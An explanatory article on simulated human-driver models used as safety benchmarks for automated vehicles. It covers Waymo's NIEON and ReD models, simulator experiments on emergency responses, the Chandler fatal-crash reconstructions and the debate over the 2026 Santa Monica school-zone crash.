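The simulated driver mostly braked at low speeds and swerved, with or without braking, at high speeds. At 15 metres per second, it was more likely to brake without swerving if the gap was long. The researchers knew of no human data detailed enough to test this pattern. They also had no human data for the 0.5-second gap, where the simulated driver sometimes crashed because it responded too slowly.

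The second conflict came from an experiment at the University of Leeds. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) put 64 people in a driving simulator on a two-lane road at 40 miles per hour. After about 13 minutes of ordinary driving, an oncoming car began to drift towards the participant's lane, 5.15 seconds before the two would collide if the participant did nothing. Each participant met only one such car, so nobody could learn to expect it.

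The car followed one of three paths. On the steep path, it crossed to the far side of the participant's lane, leaving room to pass near the centre of the road. On the shallow path, it stayed near the centre line, leaving room on the shoulder side. On the medium path, it came straight down the middle of the participant's lane.

Drivers had the same time available in each case, but the outcomes were very different. Nineteen of the 21 drivers who met the steep path got past on the centre side, and 20 of the 21 who met the shallow path got past on the shoulder side. On the medium path, 19 of 22 crashed. The other three all steered towards the centre without braking, and two then ran past the edge of the road while trying to get back into their lane.

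Johnson and colleagues attribute the crashes to uncertainty about where the oncoming car would go. Many drivers on the medium path first steered towards the shoulder, as if they expected the car to move back into its own lane, and then changed their minds. Steering towards the centre worked only because the car did not return to its lane. If it had, the three successful drivers would probably have hit it, and several who crashed would have escaped. The researchers warn against judging a manoeuvre by an outcome the driver could not have known.

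The simulated driver crashed in 6.3% of its runs on the shallow path and 82.3% on the medium path, close to the 86.4% for people. Its median response times were also close to the human ones. But Schumann and colleagues had tuned the model on these data, so the agreement shows only that the model can reproduce them. The model did not reproduce people's tendency to steer earliest on the shallow path; the simulated driver typically began at least half a second later than they did. On the steep path, many people braked first and steered only slightly at the end, while the simulated driver relied more on steering.

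The limit on planning caused some of the crashes. When the researchers let the simulated driver consider ten times as many candidate plans, the crash rate on the medium path fell to 51.6%. The number of candidate plans is thus partly a stand-in for how well people can think in an emergency, which was not measured.

### The junction test

The third conflict is the strongest test because the researchers did not tune the model to it. In a simulator study by Ziraldo and colleagues in Guelph, Canada, participants approached a junction on a green light and another car turned right on red into their lane without yielding. In one version, the car waited at the stop line and pulled out when the participant was about 4 seconds away. In the other, it crossed the line without slowing when the participant was about 1.5 seconds from the junction. Schumann and colleagues used only first encounters, 26 for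 each version, and ran the simulated driver 96 times in each.

The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Like them, it avoided most crashes with the waiting car, often hit the rolling car, and responded faster to the rolling car. It hit the rolling car slightly less often than they did, perhaps because about a tenth of the participants crashed without reacting and may have been distracted. Its response times also varied less than theirs, since one set of parameters represents every driver.

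The simulated driver expected the other car to yield because the model included traffic norms. When the researchers removed these norms, the simulated driver took the danger seriously sooner, responded earlier and avoided nearly every crash. When they removed the accumulation of surprise, so that it could make a new plan at every step, it avoided every crash with the rolling car. Human-like failures at the junction therefore depended both on expecting the other driver to yield and on taking time to give up the current plan. This is better evidence for the surprise theory than the SHRP2 regression, which covers only rear-end conflicts.

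The software, rather than an annotator, now determines the timing of the evidence, but the researchers still chose by hand the norms that define what the driver expects in each type of conflict. For the junction, they kept the same parameters but had to specify that a turning car should yield. They have also tested the model with only one other vehicle at a time, and that vehicle never reacts to what the simulated driver does.

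The results are less informative about active inference itself. Removing epistemic value, the part of the model that favors actions that gain information, made almost no difference in these conflicts. Schumann and colleagues concede that without it their model would resemble an existing engineering method for planning under uncertainty. They keep it because it matters in other situations, such as when something blocks the driver's view.

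### Why drivers wait

Drivers in the Leeds experiment took about 3.5 to 4 seconds to brake or steer, measured from when the oncoming car began to drift. The line fitted to the SHRP2 events would predict a response after only 3.05 seconds, even if the evidence had taken the full 5.15 seconds to become conclusive. Some of the difference may arise because the drift was too gradual to see at first and because the line comes from rear-end conflicts. Drivers may also have seen the danger and waited before responding.

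In *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026) use simulator experiments and recordings of real driving to describe drivers' responses as a sequence of stimulus, wait and response. When an oncoming car crossed the centre line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers began to brake about 1.0 second before impact on average, or 1.5 seconds after the crossing. When the car crossed or came into view about 3.5 seconds before impact, they began to brake about 1.3 seconds before impact, or 2.2 seconds after the car crossed or appeared. In events where the oncoming driver returned to the proper lane, late responses were associated with successful avoidance.

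A surprise threshold can reproduce these averages. Drivers used about 60% of the available time in both cases, as they would if evidence built up more slowly when the other car was further away. Muttart and colleagues also found that response times varied more when drivers had more time, as they do in a noisy accumulator. The averages therefore can't show whether drivers were still becoming convinced of the danger or were already convinced and waiting to see which way the other car would go.

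The Leeds results suggest that at least some drivers were waiting before they braked or steered. The time to the first reaction, usually lifting off the accelerator, did not differ significantly between the three paths, but the time to brake or steer did. Drivers braked or steered soonest on the shallow path, where the researchers calculated that a safe way out appeared first. A single threshold for surprise about the oncoming car does not explain why the two responses followed different patterns.

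The 2026 model offers an explanation. In one run on the steep path, the simulated driver's surprise reached the threshold and it made a new plan, but the oncoming car's future movement was so uncertain that no manoeuvre looked much better than carrying on, so it made only small adjustments. Surprise built up again, and about half a second later, when the car had moved far enough across to leave a gap, the driver's next plan was to swerve. The threshold determined when the driver reconsidered, but the delay before swerving came from the lack of a good option. This would also explain the hesitation that Green describes in drivers who meet a blocked road with nowhere to go.

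An experiment could separate the two explanations by having an oncoming car drift across in the same way for every driver, with a clear shoulder for some and a truck parked on the shoulder for others. If surprise about the car sets the timing, both groups should begin to brake or steer at the same time. If drivers wait for an escape route, those facing the truck should lift off the accelerator just as early but take longer to commit to a manoeuvre. Muttart and colleagues report that roadside obstacles change which way drivers steer.

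## Use as a human benchmark for automated vehicles

Waymo uses the response-time model to judge its own driving software, the Waymo Driver. Its benchmark, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), also models the evasive manoeuvre, because avoiding a crash depends on how hard a driver brakes and which way the driver steers, as well as on response time. The benchmark's designers accept that no real driver is always this attentive, since everyone looks away from the road at times.

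### How NIEON responds

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, explain how NIEON's response timing and evasive manoeuvres fit together. Waymo has extended the annotation rules to a library of conflict types and used further recordings of human driving to fit response times for many of them. NIEON uses a single response time for each conflict, so it never responds unusually slowly. After that time, its deceleration increases by 30 metres per second squared every second until it reaches 8.3, which takes about 0.28 seconds. If NIEON swerves, it also brakes, and it steers towards a point four metres to the side. The limits on how sharply it can swerve come from recordings of near-crashes.

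The simulation runs three responses for NIEON: braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left and braking while swerving right. It discards any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object, and counts the best remaining outcome as NIEON's. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that a human would have to choose one response. Choosing was the hard part in the Leeds head-on experiment, so in conflicts like that one NIEON is harder to beat than a real attentive driver.

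NIEON is a benchmark only for collision avoidance, which Scanlon and colleagues define as the urgent braking and steering once a conflict exists. They distinguish this from conflict avoidance, such as slowing down early or keeping a safe distance. NIEON replaces the automated vehicle when the conflict begins and starts from the speed and position the vehicle had already reached. If the vehicle approached too fast, NIEON therefore starts at the same excessive speed, and the comparison does not measure that error.

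### The pass mark in collision avoidance testing

Before Waymo lets new software drive without a human at the wheel, it tests the software in conflicts that other road users start, such as a driver running a red light. Engineers collect these conflicts from crash records, from recordings such as SHRP2 and from Waymo's own test driving. They stage many of them on a closed track, using mannequins where people would be in danger. They then replay the sensor data in simulation, where they can change the other vehicles' speeds and positions to make a conflict more urgent. They build the most dangerous conflicts, such as those at high speed, entirely in simulation.

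The engineers group the scenarios by type of conflict and by who the other road user is. To pass, the Waymo Driver must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON in each group. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated probability of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for adult pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians. Because of the grouping, good results in conflicts with cars cannot make up for poor results in conflicts with cyclists. The Waymo Driver can still do worse than NIEON in a single scenario if its totals for the group are no worse.

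Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the constant in NIEON's response-time equation, which was 0.63 seconds in the line fitted to SHRP2. It gives NIEON a faster response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, because the injuries are likely to be worse. The engineers also check that the scenarios distinguish good driving from bad, since conflicts that every driver would avoid, or that no driver could, are of little use for evaluating the software. They run NIEON with several response times, and if its collision rate in a group of scenarios barely changes, they add scenarios to that group.

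Kusano and colleagues do not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the test does not estimate a crash rate. They also leave sensor failures and similar faults to other tests. Waymo itself sets NIEON's response times and the injury thresholds and chooses the scenarios, so how hard the test is to pass depends on Waymo's choices.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues compared the Waymo Driver with NIEON in simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a ride-hailing service. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use its work or why, reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017. The researchers then left out heavy vehicles, roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, and places where the road had since changed. That left 72 crashes, with 91 drivers whom they could replace, one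 at a time, with the Waymo Driver.

Fifty-two of those drivers had started the conflict by doing something surprising, such as running a red light. The Waymo Driver did none of these things and avoided all 52 crashes. The other 39 drivers had been responding to someone else. In three of those cases another vehicle hit the Waymo Driver from behind and it could do nothing about it. In 20 it avoided the crash without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The remaining 16 developed into conflicts, and the researchers ran NIEON in these:

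| Outcome in the 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on collisions avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection collisions avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

Waymo released the study in 2022. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) published it with the same figures in April through SAE International, an engineering standards body.

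The difference in collisions avoided comes from two intersection cases, too few to show a reliable advantage. The injury results are more consistent. NIEON crashed six times, always into a vehicle turning left across its path, and the Waymo Driver had a lower injury risk in all six cases, mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve when it hit the other vehicle.

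An attentive human in these crashes would not necessarily have achieved NIEON's 84%, because NIEON entered each conflict at the Waymo Driver's speed. In one case, the human driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, but NIEON travelled at the limit because the Waymo Driver did, and it hit the turning car slightly faster than the human had. More often, using the Waymo Driver's speed probably helped NIEON, since the Waymo Driver keeps to speed limits and slows down early. Such conflict avoidance alone prevented 20 of the 36 crashes that the Waymo Driver could have avoided as the responding driver. Evasive action prevented another 12, and NIEON was a benchmark for only those 12.

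Waymo built the driving system, the benchmark and the simulator used to compare them. Some of the study's choices guard against bias. The outside firm that reconstructed the crashes did not know what the reconstructions were for, and the researchers gave every module of the Waymo Driver a delay near the slow end of its normal range. An independent group would still need Waymo's software to repeat the comparison.

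The choice of crashes is a further limit. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety*, a 2022 blog post, supports NIEON as an upper bound on human performance, but argues that a safe automated vehicle must also avoid mistakes that people rarely make. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that crashes between human drivers cannot reveal those mistakes. These crashes also cannot show how often an automated vehicle would create conflicts itself.

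### The Santa Monica crash

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car braked, but its front right corner hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

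At that point the car was in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. About 40 feet earlier, it had been in an adjacent zone with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph, a car covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to what Waymo called "our peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated the Waymo Driver's safety benefit.

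Waymo did not name the model, but it was almost certainly NIEON. Waymo introduced NIEON in 2022 in *Benchmarking AV Safety*, which described the model as an always-attentive driver and called the two papers behind it peer-reviewed. Waymo did not announce ReD, its newer reference model, until five months after the crash. If the model was NIEON, "the same situation" included driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school.

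Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about thirty years, objected to this comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the child appeared. He writes that it is normal for a child to step out from between vehicles at school dropoff. He also thinks Waymo's argument seems to follow NIEON, which measures only the reaction to a danger that is already visible.

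Some rough arithmetic shows how much the approach speed matters. Assume that a driver brakes at a steady 7 metres per second squared after 0.63 seconds, the fitted line's response time when the evidence arrives all at once. At 17 mph, the car travels 4.8 metres before the driver brakes and another 1.3 metres while slowing to 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph therefore implies that the child came into view about 6.1 metres ahead. With the same driver and the same distance, lower speeds give these results:

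| Approach speed | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits the child at just under 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops just short of the child |
| 10 mph | Stops after about 4.2 metres |

This calculation is only illustrative, because Waymo has not published the distance or the response time it used, and its pedestrian benchmark may respond in less than 0.63 seconds. With NIEON's published braking, which builds up more gradually, the implied distance rises to about 6.9 metres, and the distance needed to stop from 10 mph rises to about 4.6 metres. In both versions, an attentive human who had slowed to 10 mph would have stopped before reaching the child, whom the Waymo car hit.

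Waymo's figures are compatible with this. To slow from 17 to 6 mph within 6.1 metres at the same rate, a car must start braking about 0.33 seconds after the child appears, roughly half the human response time assumed here. The Waymo Driver may well have responded sooner than a human could, as Waymo maintains, and still have approached at a higher speed than a careful human would.

Koopman's objection is also consistent with Engström's own theory. A driver who sees children and stopped cars outside a school should think it more likely that a child will run out. That driver needs less evidence before braking and has a reason to slow down beforehand. NIEON's rules set the expectation by type of conflict, which makes its response times repeatable but takes little account of what a driver could have learned from the surroundings.

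Data on how fast attentive people drive past that school at drop-off time would settle the factual part of the dispute, but neither Waymo nor Koopman offers any. Many drivers might well pass at 20 or 25 mph, in which case the Waymo car was more cautious than most people, though perhaps still not cautious enough. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that Waymo should release its video to show, among other things, what the child was doing before she emerged.

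That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation five days after the crash. According to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school and kept to the speed limits. NIEON cannot be used to answer either question. NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB says the SUV was in a queue at a stop sign. The NTSB's page still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published findings since.

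### ReD and the hidden pedestrian

Waymo says that ReD (Reference Driver), the simulated driver from the 2026 *Nature Communications* paper, can also model proactive avoidance, in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and so never gets into the conflict. If so, ReD could supply the comparison that Koopman wants. An investigator could start ReD a few hundred metres before the school and see how fast it was going when the child appeared.

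The published tests do not show that the model can do this. Schumann and colleagues tested it on a braking car, an oncoming car and a turning car, all visible before the conflict began. None of the tests included a pedestrian. The simulated driver also began each test at a set speed and preferred to keep it, so the tests show little about how fast a careful driver would have chosen to go. The researchers list two gaps that matter for a case like Santa Monica. The model needs visual cues other than looming to perceive a pedestrian crossing from the side, because looming describes things getting closer straight ahead, and reasoning about several road users hidden behind objects needs further work.

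An earlier model gives Waymo's claim some support. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) simulated a driver passing an object that blocks the view, and showed how cautious behaviour can emerge from the same principle of active inference. ReD keeps the part of that model that assigns value to gaining information, and Schumann and colleagues report that this part affects the simulated driver's behaviour when the view is limited. But the earlier model was not built for emergencies. It would respond to a sudden danger faster than people do, because it lacks the build-up of surprise that delays ReD's response.

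The researchers have modelled caution near a blind spot and human-like emergency responses, but have not tested the two together against people facing a hidden pedestrian. A driving simulator could test this safely. Participants would drive past a row of stopped cars, sometimes with children and a crossing guard in sight, and once a child would run out. ReD would have to match both how much participants slowed down before the child appeared and how quickly they braked afterwards.

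Even if ReD matched human behaviour well, its designers would still have to decide how cautious it should be. Its caution depends on the preferred speed they set and how heavily they penalise collisions. Fitting these values to ordinary drivers would make ReD about as cautious as they are, which may not be cautious enough for a school street.

### "Competent and careful" as a standard

Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, and regulators and standards bodies use similar wording. Kusano and colleagues quote an example of a safety target from ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles. It requires an automated system to prevent any accident that a model of "a competent and careful human driver" could prevent. On a plain reading, "competent" covers the emergency response and "careful" covers the driving before it. NIEON covers only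 competence in this sense, so outperforming it does not show that a vehicle is both careful and competent.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping on motorways also relies on a driver model, and Scanlon and colleagues point out that it sets its requirements with a fixed response time. Evidence from real conflicts suggests that a fixed time near the human average is too lenient on the automated vehicle when danger develops quickly, because attentive people would respond sooner, and too strict when danger develops slowly. However, any authority can apply a fixed time without deciding what a driver expected, and a manufacturer can't adjust it in its own favour.

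ReD doesn't need annotators but poses a different problem for regulators. Schumann and colleagues built the model to behave like people, so it crashes in many of the conflicts where people crash. A vehicle could match it on the medium path of the head-on test and still crash most of the time. NIEON, which gets the best of three manoeuvres, may be a stricter standard in such conflicts. Replacing NIEON with ReD would make the benchmark more realistic but could make it easier to pass, unless regulators require vehicles to outperform the model by some margin.

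Waymo says it is working with researchers, regulators and standards bodies, including SAE, to agree on how to use such models. It has also released ReD's research code under a licence that allows research, teaching, personal experiments and scientific publication, including benchmarking for published studies, but excludes commercial use. A rival manufacturer therefore could not use the code to approve its own vehicles. University researchers could use the code to run the hidden-pedestrian test and check how much ReD's results change when they alter the 13 parameters that Schumann and colleagues set by hand.
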